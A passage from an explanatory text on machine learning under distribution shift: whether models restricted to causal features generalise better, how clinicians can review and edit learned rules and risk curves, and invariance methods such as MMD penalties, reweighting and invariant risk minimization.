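As for the second assumption, Nastl and Hardt point out that social scientists rarely expect a causal relationship to hold everywhere. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but did much less in California.

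Even when both assumptions hold, the rule has a cost. Suppose that X1 is a cause of the target Y, and X2 is an effect of it:

- X1 has variance 1.
- Y = X1 + noise of variance 1.
- X2 = Y + noise of variance 0.25 in training.

The best model with both features predicts 0.2 × X1 + 0.8 × X2, with a mean squared error of 0.2. The best model with X1 alone has an error of 1. X2 is so useful because it measures Y fairly precisely, whereas X1 accounts for only half of Y's variance.

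Now suppose that the variance of X2's noise becomes s in a new setting. The first model's mistake on each case is 0.2 times the noise in Y minus 0.8 times the noise in X2, so its mean squared error is

0.2² × 1 + 0.8² × s = 0.04 + 0.64s.

The model with X1 alone still has an error of 1, so it has the lower error only when s exceeds 1.5, six times the value in training.

| Noise variance of X2 (s) | Error with both features | Error with X1 alone | Error with both, after refitting |
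|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (training) | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 1 | 0.75 |

The last column shows the error of a model refitted in the new setting. This error is s/(1 + s), which is always below 1, so X2 never becomes useless. The problem is that the first model still gives X2 a weight of 0.8 when a smaller weight would be better.

If the second assumption fails, the causal model can do far worse than the model that uses both features. Suppose X1 stops affecting Y, so that Y is only noise, while X2 still measures Y as well as it did in training. The error with X1 alone rises to 2, but the error with both features is only 0.24.

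The rule is also stricter than it needs to be, because some effects of the target are stable. Kostin and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model of skin cancer, which has two causes and two symptoms. Only one of the symptoms shifts between populations, by an amount t. In units where each source of noise has variance 1, the error is 1 with the causes alone, 1/2 with the causes and the stable symptom, and 1/3 + t²/9 with all four features. Using all four is therefore best until t reaches about 1.2, and better than using the causes alone until t reaches about 2.4. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization (2025)* gives a more extreme example, in which the direct causes give an error rate of 20% in every setting, while a stable effect of the target gives a much lower rate by itself.

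If there are no unrecorded common causes, the modeller can find the largest stable set from the graph by removing each direct effect of the target whose mechanism may change, along with everything downstream of it. Besides listing causes, the experts have to judge whether the mechanism behind each direct effect may change.

### Testing causal features on 16 tasks

Nastl and Hardt tested whether models limited to causal features do better in new settings. They used 16 classification tasks with tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset came divided into settings, such as racial groups in the diabetes task.

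They sorted the features themselves, after consulting published research, government institutions and a medical practitioner. They counted a feature as *causal* only if it almost certainly affects the target and the reverse effect is hard to argue for. A wider group of *arguably causal* features also included those that plausibly affect the target, even if the target might affect them too. They also considered some features in five of the tasks anti-causal.

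The diabetes task had 25 features, of which they classed four as causal: sex, education, marital status and past smoking. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal, because people often change what they eat after a diagnosis and insulin treatment can cause weight gain. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal. So was health insurance, since the cost of treatment gives people with diabetes a reason to get insured.

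Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models, using both standard methods and methods designed for distribution shift. In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, both in the training settings and in new ones. Models with the arguably causal features were also at least as accurate as models with the strictly causal ones in every task.

The models with causal features also didn't keep their accuracy better in a new setting. In seven tasks, models with all the features lost significantly less accuracy. The model with causal features lost less only when predicting hospital deaths, where it predicted the most common outcome for everyone. Models with causal features came close to predicting the same outcome for everyone in seven of the tasks.

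In the training settings, models using only the anti-causal features did no better than always predicting the same outcome, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in new settings. Surprisingly, adding these features to the causal ones still improved accuracy in new settings in all five tasks.

Since some of the sorting was bound to be wrong, Nastl and Hardt repeated the tests after moving single features in or out of the causal groups. They also tried 500 random subsets of the features for each task. Hardly any subsets did better than the full set in new settings, and those that did all came from one task, predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. They all lacked the feature recording which skill the question tested. This does not support using only causal features, because the skill is clearly a cause of whether the student answers correctly. Nastl and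 Hardt could not explain why these subsets did better.

The result is partly due to how little information the strict lists contained. For hospital deaths, five of 7,491 features counted as causal and 1,445 as arguably causal. In 15 of the 16 tasks, models using the wider list, which included arguable causes, lost an amount of accuracy in new settings that was indistinguishable from the loss with all features. The study is therefore much stronger evidence against using a short list of clear causes than against using the wider list.

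Nastl and Hardt also did not test the selection diagram. They sorted features by whether each one causes the target, without marking which mechanisms were likely to change. Their scheme would have classed both a stable symptom and a hospital's watermark as anti-causal.

They conclude that the theory's assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind, though they do not claim to have refuted it. They say its supporters now need to provide real datasets where causal methods succeed. In their simulations, causal features did best only after a strong shift. They say causal methods may still be useful for predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital and for predicting hospital deaths after a change of records system. They also suggest why using all the features works so well. If settings differ only in how common each kind of person is, the best predictor in one setting is also the best in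 the others, and a model with more features can come closer to it.

### Replies and later tests

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) attributes the result to unrecorded common causes that differ between settings. In the paper's simulation, Y rises with X within each setting, but a model trained on the combined data learns that Y falls as X rises, because an unrecorded variable affects both. A feature that carries information about this variable improves predictions even if it has no effect on Y, but a test for being a cause would exclude it.

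Their evidence that this happens in real data is less direct. In eight of the datasets from the earlier study, they found that the features, the target and the relationship between them all differed across settings. A changing common cause would produce this pattern, but so could several separate changes. They asked a language model, GPT-4o, rather than domain experts, what the common causes might be. One of its suggestions was that a state's economic policies affect both household income and who receives food stamps.

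Reddy and colleagues repeated the comparison of the three feature groups. With XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, average accuracy in new settings was 69.9% with causal features, 76.7% with arguably causal features and 77.0% with all features. Nearly all the gain over causal features alone came from adding the arguably causal ones. Three of the other four methods did slightly better with the arguably causal features than with all features, though none matched XGBoost.

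Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) tested larger shifts in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, using records of 400,000 patients from nine intensive care databases in the United States, Europe and China. In their example, vasopressors raise blood pressure in any hospital, but their link with death depends on how readily doctors give them to the sickest patients. Dropping the drug from the model would lose the stable link as well as the unstable one.

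Londschien and colleagues therefore kept such features and added a training penalty to even out the model's average error across databases. This improved predictions in new hospitals, especially those that differed most from the training data, such as a children's hospital in China. The result fits the two-feature example, where protecting against a shift helps only when the shift is large.

*CAFE (2026)* also uses causal structure without a strict list of permitted features. Its method builds new features from existing ones, guided by an approximate causal structure. The resulting models kept between 91.4% and 95.2% of their performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of those three shifts, features built by a correlation-based method did worse than the original ones. Using more features is therefore not always better, at least when an algorithm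 creates them.

Kostin and colleagues consider a modeller who has a few records with known outcomes from the new setting. The modeller can train one model on each feature set that might be stable and another on all the features, then use the new records to choose among them. The number of records needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in error between the better and the worse model. In the two-feature example, Δ is 0.96 when s = 3 but only 0.064 when s = 1.6. Choosing between the models therefore takes about 15 times as many records when s = 1.6, although a wrong choice also adds much less error.

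An expert's account is therefore useful even when incomplete, because it narrows down the models to compare. In the skin cancer example, four new records were too few to choose reliably after a medium-sized shift, and the results generally got worse as the number of feature sets to choose from increased. The results were much better with eight records.

### When to drop, keep or bar a feature

The case for dropping a feature is strongest when its link with the target comes from how the data was collected. There is no reason to expect a watermark to predict COVID-19 at another hospital, and the medical information is elsewhere in the image. Whether to drop a real symptom depends on how much its link with the target could change, so experts should estimate how much the relationship an arrow represents might change, as well as whether it might.

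Whether to keep X2 also depends on how likely a change is. Suppose the noise variance of X2 will either stay at 0.25 or jump to 3. Keeping X2 gives a lower average error unless the probability of a jump is above about 45%. Someone who cares mainly about the worst case might still drop X2, because the error with it after a jump is nearly twice the error with X1 alone.

In other cases, dropping the feature is not enough. Without the asthma column, the pneumonia model would still underestimate the risk asthmatic patients face at home. To correct this, the modeller would need to know which patients received intensive care, or get an estimate of the risk from another source.

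Keeping a feature and monitoring it is reasonable if its link is likely to change slowly and someone can act on a warning. Some warnings can come before outcomes are known. In the two-feature example, the variance of X2 − X1 is 1 + s. It is 1.25 in training and reaches 2.5 when X1 alone becomes the better model. But more noise in Y could cause the same rise, and then dropping X2 would be a mistake. A few records with known outcomes would show which had happened. Monitoring is less reliable when the model affects treatment, because its predictions can help bring about the outcomes used to check them.

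Some features are off limits for reasons other than accuracy. For example, a law might forbid an insurer to use a customer's sex, even though Nastl and Hardt class sex as a cause of diabetes. Reddy and colleagues warn that a model that learns a different relationship for each setting may exploit sensitive information and make unfair predictions, and that removing this information can reduce accuracy. The finding that models predict best with all their features suggests that such a ban will reduce accuracy somewhat, but it is not an argument against the ban.

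## Asking experts to review what a model has learned

Experts can also review a model after it has been trained on all the data. The modeller shows them the patterns it has learned, then weakens or removes the ones they reject. Experts have to be able to read the patterns, so researchers use models made of if-then rules or risk curves, extract a causal graph from a neural network, or label the internal features of a language model.

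Experts can find it easier to judge a pattern than to think of one. In *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients*, Trojan, Laurenzi and colleagues (2024) asked an expert to write rules for predicting when cancer patients at home would need an unplanned consultation or hospital stay. One rule was fever, fatigue, joint pain and cough together. In the symptom diaries of 214 patients, the expert's rules caught none of the 54 events. Rules that an algorithm learned from the diaries caught 19% of the situations they were meant to flag, though only 5% of their alerts were correct. Two oncologists understood the learned rules well enough to suggest changes, such as tightening a condition or ordering a blood test instead of a consultation. Only one expert wrote the original rules, and Trojan and colleagues think those rules might have caught more events with better thresholds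 for symptom severity.

### Rating groups of patients

Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, asked practising clinicians to review a model that predicted which intensive care patients would die in hospital. The data covered 24,508 cases from a Boston hospital, each with 17 features. A boosting algorithm first built many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Every path through a tree became a rule, such as "over 75, with systolic blood pressure below 80 and a coma score below 10". A regression then gave each rule a weight and set most of the weights to zero, leaving 126 of about 2,000 rules.

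Fifteen hospital and intensive care clinicians in San Francisco were each paid $100 to rate these rules. For each rule, they saw typical values for the patients who met it next to those for all patients. They then judged on a five-point scale whether the group's risk of death was higher or lower than average, without seeing how many of the group had died. They took about 41 minutes on average to make the 126 ratings. Reviewing all 24,508 cases one by one would have been impossible.

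The researchers ranked the rules from lowest to highest risk twice, once by the share of patients who died and once by the clinicians' average rating. They then subtracted one rank from the other:

gap = rank in the data − rank given by the clinicians

A large negative gap means that the clinicians considered a group much riskier than the records suggest. The final model chooses the weights of the rules to minimise

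prediction error + λ × Σ (|gap| / SD) × |weight|,

where the sum runs over all the rules and SD is the standard deviation of the clinicians' ratings of each rule. The number λ sets how far to trust the clinicians over the data. If it is zero, their ratings have no effect, and if it is very large, only rules with no gap survive. A simpler version drops every rule whose gap exceeds a threshold.

The rules below come from *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025), a later study that used the same method. Its model predicts whether a child in intensive care will successfully come off a ventilator 12 hours later. A higher rank means a better chance of success.

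| Children who meet the rule | Rank in the data | Clinicians' rank | SD | Gap / SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator for only 12 hours, slightly less sedated than average | 1 | 43 | 0.65 | −65 |
| Low ventilator pressures, little or no leg movement | 11 | 33 | 1.06 | −21 |
| High ventilator pressure 8 to 12 hours earlier | 4 | 10 | 0.33 | −18 |

For the first rule, the calculation gives (1 − 43) / 0.65 ≈ −65, the largest disagreement in the study. The other two rules receive similar penalties, although their gaps are 22 places and only 6. The clinicians were divided about the low pressures but gave similar ratings for the high pressure.

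Dividing by the standard deviation of the clinicians' ratings gives them the most influence where they agree, which does harm if they share a misconception. Gennatas and colleagues also tried a formula in which the spread of the ratings can change the penalty by at most 20%.

### What the disagreements revealed

One of the most disputed rules in the Boston data described patients with a fast pulse and the lowest scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how responsive a patient is. The clinicians ranked this group 43 places riskier than it ranked in the data. They differed because staff cannot assess the responsiveness of intubated patients, who have a breathing tube in the windpipe, and the database recorded the lowest possible score for all of them. Among patients with a score below 8, 28% of those who were not intubated died, compared with 19% of those who were. The clinicians were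 right about comas, but many of the patients with low scores were intubated.

The second problem was with the oxygen ratio, which compares the oxygen in a patient's blood with the oxygen in the air they breathe in. A high ratio is a good sign, yet more patients with high ratios died than the clinicians expected. The ratio was missing for 54% of patients, and the training data used the average, 332.6, instead. About 6% of the patients with missing ratios were intubated, compared with 60% of those with a measured ratio.

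A rule that required a ratio above 336.67 therefore left out everyone with a filled-in value, and most of the remaining patients were intubated. Above that cut-off, 13% of intubated patients died, compared with 4.6% of the others. The 17 features did not include intubation, so the model was using the oxygen ratio as a stand-in for it.

The researchers could see from the ratings where to look, but to find out what was wrong, they had to write to the database's maintainers and get intubation records from a later release.

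In other cases, Gennatas and colleagues concluded that the clinicians were wrong. They underrated the danger of high levels of urea and bilirubin in the blood, both known risk factors. The clinicians also seemed to overrate the risk of old age. They ranked one group, with a median age of 81 but otherwise fairly normal readings, 48 places higher for risk than it ranked in the data.

The conclusion about age is less certain. The median oxygen ratio in that group was 332.6, exactly the value used to fill in missing data, so probably many of these patients were not intubated. The clinicians could not have known this, and it may partly explain why so few of the patients died.

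A large gap is therefore a reason to investigate a rule, but it does not prove that the rule is spurious. The formula penalises a rule equally whether the clinicians or the data are misleading.

### Testing the reviewed models on new data

Gennatas and colleagues tested their models on a later release of the same hospital's records. It contained the original patients, with some variables recoded, and new patients treated from 2008 to 2012. Dropping the most disputed rules improved predictions for both groups but made them worse on held-out records from the original release. But performance fell when only the 53 least disputed rules were left. Models without the most disputed rules needed about 400 training cases to approach their best performance on the recoded data, while models with all the rules needed about 800.

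These results make it hard to choose λ. The usual method is to compare several values on held-out training data, but the spurious links still hold there, so with enough data this method would set λ to zero. Choosing λ well requires data from a different setting, ideally another hospital.

Digitale and colleagues trained on data from children in one hospital's intensive care unit and tested on data from that unit and one at a second hospital, although both hospitals belong to the same academic health system. The 25 reviewers were 19 doctors, four nurses and two respiratory therapists, all working in paediatric intensive care. They took a median of about 20 minutes to rate the 46 rules.

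Without the three most disputed rules, the AUC in the second unit rose from 0.791 to 0.799. In the original unit it went from 0.817 to 0.814, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With the gain in the second unit, the model would rank about seven more pairs of cases correctly out of every 1,000, which Digitale and colleagues consider unlikely to matter clinically. This was also the largest gain among seven versions of the method, and the researchers had no separate data for choosing a version. The other six gained between 0.003 and 0.006.

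It can be hard to tell whether the clinicians or the data are right, as with the most disputed rule. None of the children in the training data who met this rule came off the ventilator successfully 12 hours later. Digitale and colleagues suspect that the clinicians imagined a child whom staff already considered ready after 12 hours, but the rule only meant that the child was on a ventilator at that point. The training data were misleading too, because such children had a higher chance of success in the test data, 0.2 in the original unit and 0.4 in the second.

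Another difficulty is that the model's outcome counts a child as not successfully extubated if nobody tried to remove the tube, so the model mainly predicts when clinicians decide to remove it. The reviewers' ratings could reflect clinicians' habits in making that decision, as well as knowledge of which children can breathe unaided.

*Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gave experts a larger role. Its system uses four vital signs to warn intensive care staff that a patient's circulation or breathing is about to become unstable. The system began with 3,198 rules, which a regression cut to 389. Three clinical experts then scored each rule for plausibility. The researchers dropped a rule if all three experts gave it the lowest score and it was among the least accurate third. They also removed rules in which the same vital sign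 was both rising and falling, which left 180. Finally, 15 experts examined the cases in which each rule raised an alert and revised its conditions by majority vote.

Requiring low accuracy as well as low plausibility protects good rules from experts' mistakes. But it also protects spurious rules that predict well in the training data, which are the ones reviewers most need to catch.

Wang and colleagues trained the system on patients in Guangzhou and tested it on records from the Boston hospital. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a system catches most events and most of its alerts are correct. The reviewed rules scored 0.53, compared with 0.48 for the original model at its best setting. More than 70% of the rules' alerts were correct, but they caught only 1,045 of 2,529 events and gave a median warning of 20 minutes. The original model caught 1,109 and gave 40 minutes' warning,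 but raised more false alarms. The higher score may not be entirely due to the experts, because the researchers also retuned the rules' thresholds after the review.

### Editing risk curves

Some models allow experts to correct a pattern directly. An *additive model* adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

log-odds of death = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(temperature) + f₃(asthma) + …

Each f is a curve that a clinician can look at, and changing one doesn't change the others. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) introduces GAM Changer, a tool for editing these curves on screen. Users can flatten a section, join two points with a straight line, or make a section only rise or only fall. The paper's examples come from two physicians on the research team.

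One physician edited a model that predicts whether a child will receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The predicted risk peaked at a body temperature of about 96°F. There is no physiological reason for it to be higher there than at 95°F, so the physician replaced the peak with a straight line. The predicted risk also dipped between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors were waiting to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The physician flattened the dip so that the model would not underestimate how sick these children were.

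The same physician was more careful with breathing rate. A straight line would have removed the curve's plateau at moderately fast rates. The plateau probably contained real information, because asthma and bronchiolitis, a common lung infection, make children breathe faster without sepsis. So the physician chose the smallest change that would stop the risk from falling as breathing got faster.

In the pneumonia model, patients over 100 had about the same predicted risk as people 30 years younger. The team raised their predicted risk to that of slightly younger patients, which reduced accuracy by 0.0004, or two patients in a sample of 5,000. They also set the effect of asthma to zero, but noted that asthma might actually raise the risk. Overall accuracy doesn't help much in judging such edits, because most affect few patients.

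Editing the asthma curve leaves the curves of related features such as wheezing unchanged, whereas training without the asthma column changes them. Some of those curves may also need editing.

An odd curve can accurately reflect how doctors treat patients. Lengerich and colleagues found that in three releases of the Boston records, the risk of death rises as blood sodium climbs above the healthy range, then starts to fall at about 150 milliequivalents per litre. The newest release, which includes treatments, shows that doctors gave more water and electrolytes from about that level. Before editing a curve, reviewers can check whether treatment changes where it bends. They may also have to repeat the review as care changes. For example, a steep rise in risk with blood urea in the oldest release had become much smaller in the newest.

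Reviewers do not always agree on what to change. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists, four of whom worked in finance, to edit a model of loan repayment. The model predicted a higher chance of repayment as applicants' debt rose from 0% to 3% of income. Five of the seven thought this made sense, since people with hardly any debt may have little experience with loans. Two of those five still raised the scores of applicants with little debt, one of them because they thought the model should not penalize people for having no debt. Another left the pattern alone, and another wanted to ask finance experts first.

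The decision not to penalise people for having no debt is a judgement about fairness, and it could be a good reason for an edit even if the pattern is causal. The sepsis edits also involved a value judgement, because the physician preferred false alarms to missed cases. Wang and colleagues say they might edit in the opposite direction for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm. They warn that the tool cannot prevent someone from adding a harmful bias, although it records every edit so that others can check and undo it.

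Agreeing on the criteria in advance may make reviews more consistent. *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicted which patients would return to intensive care within three days of leaving. Two senior physicians and the model's developer first agreed on what would count as a problem, then went through the model's curves one by one and removed the problematic ones entirely.

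The final model had an AUC of 0.680, almost the same as the 0.681 of an earlier version with 80 curves that nobody had reviewed. The researchers also tested the approach on the Boston records, but they retrained the model there first, so the test does not show whether the review helped the original model work in a new hospital.

### Contesting a graph extracted from a neural network

An ordinary neural network has no separate curves to edit. Russo and Toni (2022), in *Causal Discovery and Knowledge Injection for Contestable Neural Networks*, propose extracting a causal graph from the network and letting experts strike out arrows. They train the network to predict every feature from the others, as well as the target. The strength of a possible arrow from A to B depends on the weights that connect A to the part of the network that predicts B:

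strength(A → B) = √(sum of the squared weights from A)

The graph includes an arrow from A to B if its strength is above a threshold and greater than that of the reverse arrow. When an expert rejects an arrow, the algorithm sets its weights to zero and continues training without them. The expert then reviews the new graph, and the process repeats until they have no more objections. Removing the arrow from A to B guarantees that the network no longer uses A directly to predict B, but A can still influence the prediction through other features.

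Russo and Toni demonstrated the method on census data, where the task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The extracted graph had arrows from income to age and sex. The researchers reviewed the graph themselves, without outside experts, using common-sense assumptions such as that none of the other features can cause a person's age, sex or race. Removing the arrows that broke these assumptions cut the total from 46 to 30.

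With 20,000 training records, the AUC was 0.86 both before and after this change, compared with 0.76 for the original network. The whole improvement came from an earlier step, in which the researchers tried several thresholds and kept the one that predicted best. The corrections were unlikely to affect accuracy much, because the removed arrows pointed to features such as age and sex, and the network could still use all the same features to predict income. A more informative test would have experts remove an arrow that points to the target and improves predictions in training, and then test the network in a new setting.

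An extracted graph can also hide an error that a risk curve would reveal. An arrow's strength is never negative, so it does not show whether a feature raises or lowers the target. If a network trained on the pneumonia records produced an arrow from asthma to death, a doctor would be right to approve it, but she would not see that the network had learned asthma lowers the risk.

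## Training a model to be invariant to a named feature

A clinician who distrusts the asthma column can ask the modeller to delete it or redraw its risk curve. In photographs and text, the distrusted feature has no column of its own. The background of a bird photograph may take up most of the pixels, and a reviewer's mood affects the adjectives, length and much else in a review.

Once an expert names a feature or setting the model should ignore, the modeller can add an *invariance constraint*, a training penalty or rule that keeps the model's output from changing with it. Training also needs examples that carry information about that feature or setting, and what people have to supply depends on the method.

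| What people supply | Example | Method |
|---|---|---|
| The value of the feature in each training example | The patient's sex for each chest X-ray | Penalty on the link between the feature and the output |
| A division of the data into settings | The country each photograph comes from | Invariant risk minimization |
| Edited examples | A negative film review and its positive rewrite | Counterfactually augmented data |
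| Labels for properties the model should use | Whether an X-ray shows a bone spur | Concept bottleneck |

In most of the experiments below, the researchers chose the spurious feature themselves and strengthened its link with the target. These experiments can show whether a constraint works once someone has named the right feature, but not how often experts would name it.

### The right penalty depends on the causal graph

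Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from stress tests, in which someone changes a detail that should not matter and checks whether the prediction changes. For example, replacing "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food" should not make a review seem more or less positive. Let Z be the feature that should not matter, and let X(z) be the input that would have existed if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A model f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

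f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

Ordinary data contain only one version of each review, so nobody can check this equation directly. But it implies a form of statistical independence between the model's output and Z, which people can check if they have labels for Z. The causal graph determines which form of independence to check.

Suppose that the target causes the text. A viewer decides on a star rating Y and writes a film review to explain it, and the model has to predict the rating without being influenced by the film's genre. An invariant model then satisfies

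f(X) ⊥ Z | Y,

meaning that among reviews with the same rating, its predictions have the same distribution for every genre. They need not have the same distribution overall. If 70% of romantic comedies and 40% of horror films get positive reviews, even a perfect model will predict "positive" more often for the comedies. A penalty on that difference would make the model less accurate.

Now suppose that the text causes the target. Shoppers read a product review and vote on whether it is helpful, and the model has to predict the votes without being influenced by whether the review is positive or negative. Suppose also that books get more positive reviews than other products, and that people who buy books vote "helpful" more readily. An invariant model now satisfies

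f(X) ⊥ Z,

with nothing held fixed. Holding the votes fixed would cause the same trouble as holding the cough fixed when asking about asthma and pneumonia, because votes are a common effect of the writing and the product. Among reviews with many votes, the negative ones are less likely to be about books, so they probably got their votes by being well written. A model that judged only the writing would score them higher than positive reviews with the same number of votes, and the conditional penalty would discourage this.

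The right version also depends on how people selected the data. If the text causes the votes, but sentiment and votes are correlated only because of which reviews someone included, the conditional version is again the right one. The expert therefore has to explain where the labels and examples came from, as well as which feature is spurious.

To enforce either condition, Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss:

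loss = prediction error + λ × distance between the model's outputs for Z = 0 and Z = 1.

The distance is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which is zero when the two groups of outputs have the same distribution. The conditional version is the sum of the MMDs calculated separately for each value of the target.

They tested both penalties on Amazon reviews with BERT, a language model from 2018. In one task, the model predicted whether a product had the tag "Clothing". This task is anti-causal because the product shapes the review. The researchers selected reviews so that the tag correlated with sentiment, then replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa. The conditional penalty made the predictions less sensitive to this swap. The unconditional penalty, which is based on the wrong causal graph for this task, made them more sensitive.

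In another anti-causal test, the researchers altered the words "the" and "a" so that they carried information about the target. With the best conditional penalty, reversing the alteration changed the predicted label in 1.4% of reviews. The best unconditional penalty lowered this only to 2.8% and also reduced accuracy. For the helpfulness votes, where the text is the cause, the unconditional penalty gave the best results in new settings. Without a penalty, the model did worse than chance once the link between sentiment and votes reversed.

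Meeting the condition does not guarantee invariance. A model could raise some scores and lower others whenever the feature changes, yet still produce the same overall distribution for both groups. Invariance can also discard useful information. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which readers find helpful in any setting, but a model that is invariant to sentiment cannot use detail that comes from enthusiasm. Experts therefore need to consider whether the model should ignore every effect of the feature or only its spurious link with the target.

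### Giving more weight to the exceptions

*Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) combines a penalty with reweighting. Its main example is again classifying photographs of water birds and land birds. The bird (Y) and the background (V) both affect the photograph, and they are correlated, but neither causes the other. Training requires background labels, but the trained model can classify new photographs without them.

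Each photograph gets the weight

u = P(Y) × P(V) / P(Y, V),

which is the share of such photographs there would be if bird and background were unrelated, divided by their actual share. Suppose that half the birds are water birds and that the background matches the bird 90% of the time. Each matching combination makes up 45% of the data and each mismatching one 5%, and without the correlation each would make up 25%. The weights are therefore 0.25 / 0.45 ≈ 0.56 and 0.25 / 0.05 = 5.

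| Photograph | Number in 1,000 | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water bird on water | 450 | 0.56 | 250 |
| Land bird on land | 450 | 0.56 | 250 |
| Water bird on land | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| Land bird on water | 50 | 5 | 250 |

In the weighted data, the background no longer helps to predict the bird. But 100 of the 1,000 photographs now have half the total weight. By a common rule of thumb for effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights, the weighted set has about as much information as 360 unweighted photographs. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes another problem, which is that a large network may memorise the few exceptions instead of learning what the birds look like.

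This is why Makar and colleagues add a penalty. Their full loss is

Σ uᵢ × error(h(φ(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + α × MMD²(φ on water, φ on land),

where φ is the network's internal representation of a photograph and h is the final step that turns it into a prediction. The MMD term uses the same weights. It is an unconditional penalty, even though the task is anti-causal. That would normally be the wrong choice, but the weights have already removed the correlation between bird and background, so a perfect model would no longer incur the penalty.

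Accuracy on held-out training data is a poor way to choose α, the strength of the penalty, just as it is for λ, which sets how far to trust clinicians' ratings. Makar and colleagues therefore first discard every model whose representations still differ significantly between backgrounds, then choose the most accurate of the rest.

The researchers made training photographs by pasting birds onto backgrounds, with bird and background matching 90% of the time. When trained on these photographs, the combined method beat the alternatives, especially on the test sets that differed most from the training data. The researchers also tried real chest X-rays, where the task was to detect pneumonia and the spurious feature was the patient's sex. They left out most of the women without pneumonia, so that 90% of the women in the training data had the disease and 90% of the men did not. The table gives the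 average AUC over five runs.

| Training method | Same link with sex as in training | No link with sex |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Unconditional penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Conditional penalty only | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Weights and unconditional penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The conditional penalty suits the graph, but Makar and colleagues suspect it is hard to estimate because each small batch of training images has to be split by diagnosis as well as by sex. The combined method did best once the link was gone, but its AUC still fell by 0.10, which suggests the model kept using the patient's sex to some extent.

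The weights also work only if the data include some exceptions to the spurious link. If every water bird in the data were on water, P(Y, V) would be zero for water birds on land, and no weight could make up for the missing examples. An expert who knows that the link is spurious could then ask someone to collect a few photographs of water birds on land.

### Comparing settings instead of labelling the feature

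*Invariant risk minimization* (IRM) doesn't require anyone to label the spurious feature. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, assume only that the data come from several known settings. Suppose that 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, and 90% in another. Grass predicts cows in both countries, but not equally well, whereas the shape of a cow should be just as informative in either. IRM looks for a representation φ for which the same classifier w is the best one in every setting:

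minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ φ),
subject to w being the best classifier for φ in each setting e,

where Rᵉ is the average error in setting e.

In their numerical example, as in the earlier one, X1 is a cause of the target Y and X2 is an effect. Here the settings differ in σ², the variance of both X1 and the noise in Y, while the noise in X2 always has variance 1. When σ² is 10, the best weights for X1 and X2 are 0.09 and 0.91. When σ² is 20, they are 0.05 and 0.95. So no model that uses both features is the best in both settings. With X1 alone, the best weight is 1 in both, so IRM keeps X1 and drops X2.

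This idea was attractive because it needed neither a causal graph nor a list of spurious features. The resulting model should also work for any value of σ², even far outside the range from 10 to 20. But the proof covers only linear models and can require many settings, such as about 19 for 10 input features and a one-dimensional representation. In experiments, Arjovsky and colleagues found that two settings were often enough.

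The exact problem is hard to solve, so they proposed an approximation called IRMv1. It multiplies the model's output by a number w, fixed at 1, and adds the following penalty for each setting:

λ × (slope of Rᵉ at w = 1)².

If scaling the output up or down would reduce the error in some setting, the slope of the error with respect to that scaling is not zero, and training adds a penalty.

A model can avoid this penalty without learning anything useful. Arjovsky and colleagues introduced a test with coloured digits, in which the label depends on the digit, but a quarter of the labels are flipped at random. The colour matches the label in 80% of the images in one training setting, 90% in the other and 10% in the test setting. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports that, on a version of this test, ordinary training gave an average loss of 0.36 in training and 1.44 in the test.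 One way of fitting IRMv1 gave 0.69 in both, which is the loss from assigning every image a 50% chance of either label. Those predictions are perfectly invariant, but a model that recognised the digits and ignored their colour could reach a loss of about 0.56.

A model can also look invariant in training and fail later. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a model that almost entirely avoids the IRM penalty. This model makes the same predictions as the ideal invariant model on nearly all the training data, but matches an ordinary model on all other inputs. In a sufficiently different setting, most inputs are unlike the training data, so it makes the same mistakes as the ordinary model. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) finds that the practical form of IRM can do worse than ordinary training even on problems with only two binary features.

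In an influential comparison, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, two of IRM's inventors, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), tested nine algorithms on seven datasets and found that carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as the best methods then known. They also argued that a method for handling new settings is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose among trained models, since nobody has test data from the new setting. Ordinary training did similarly well in the 16-task comparison of causal features.

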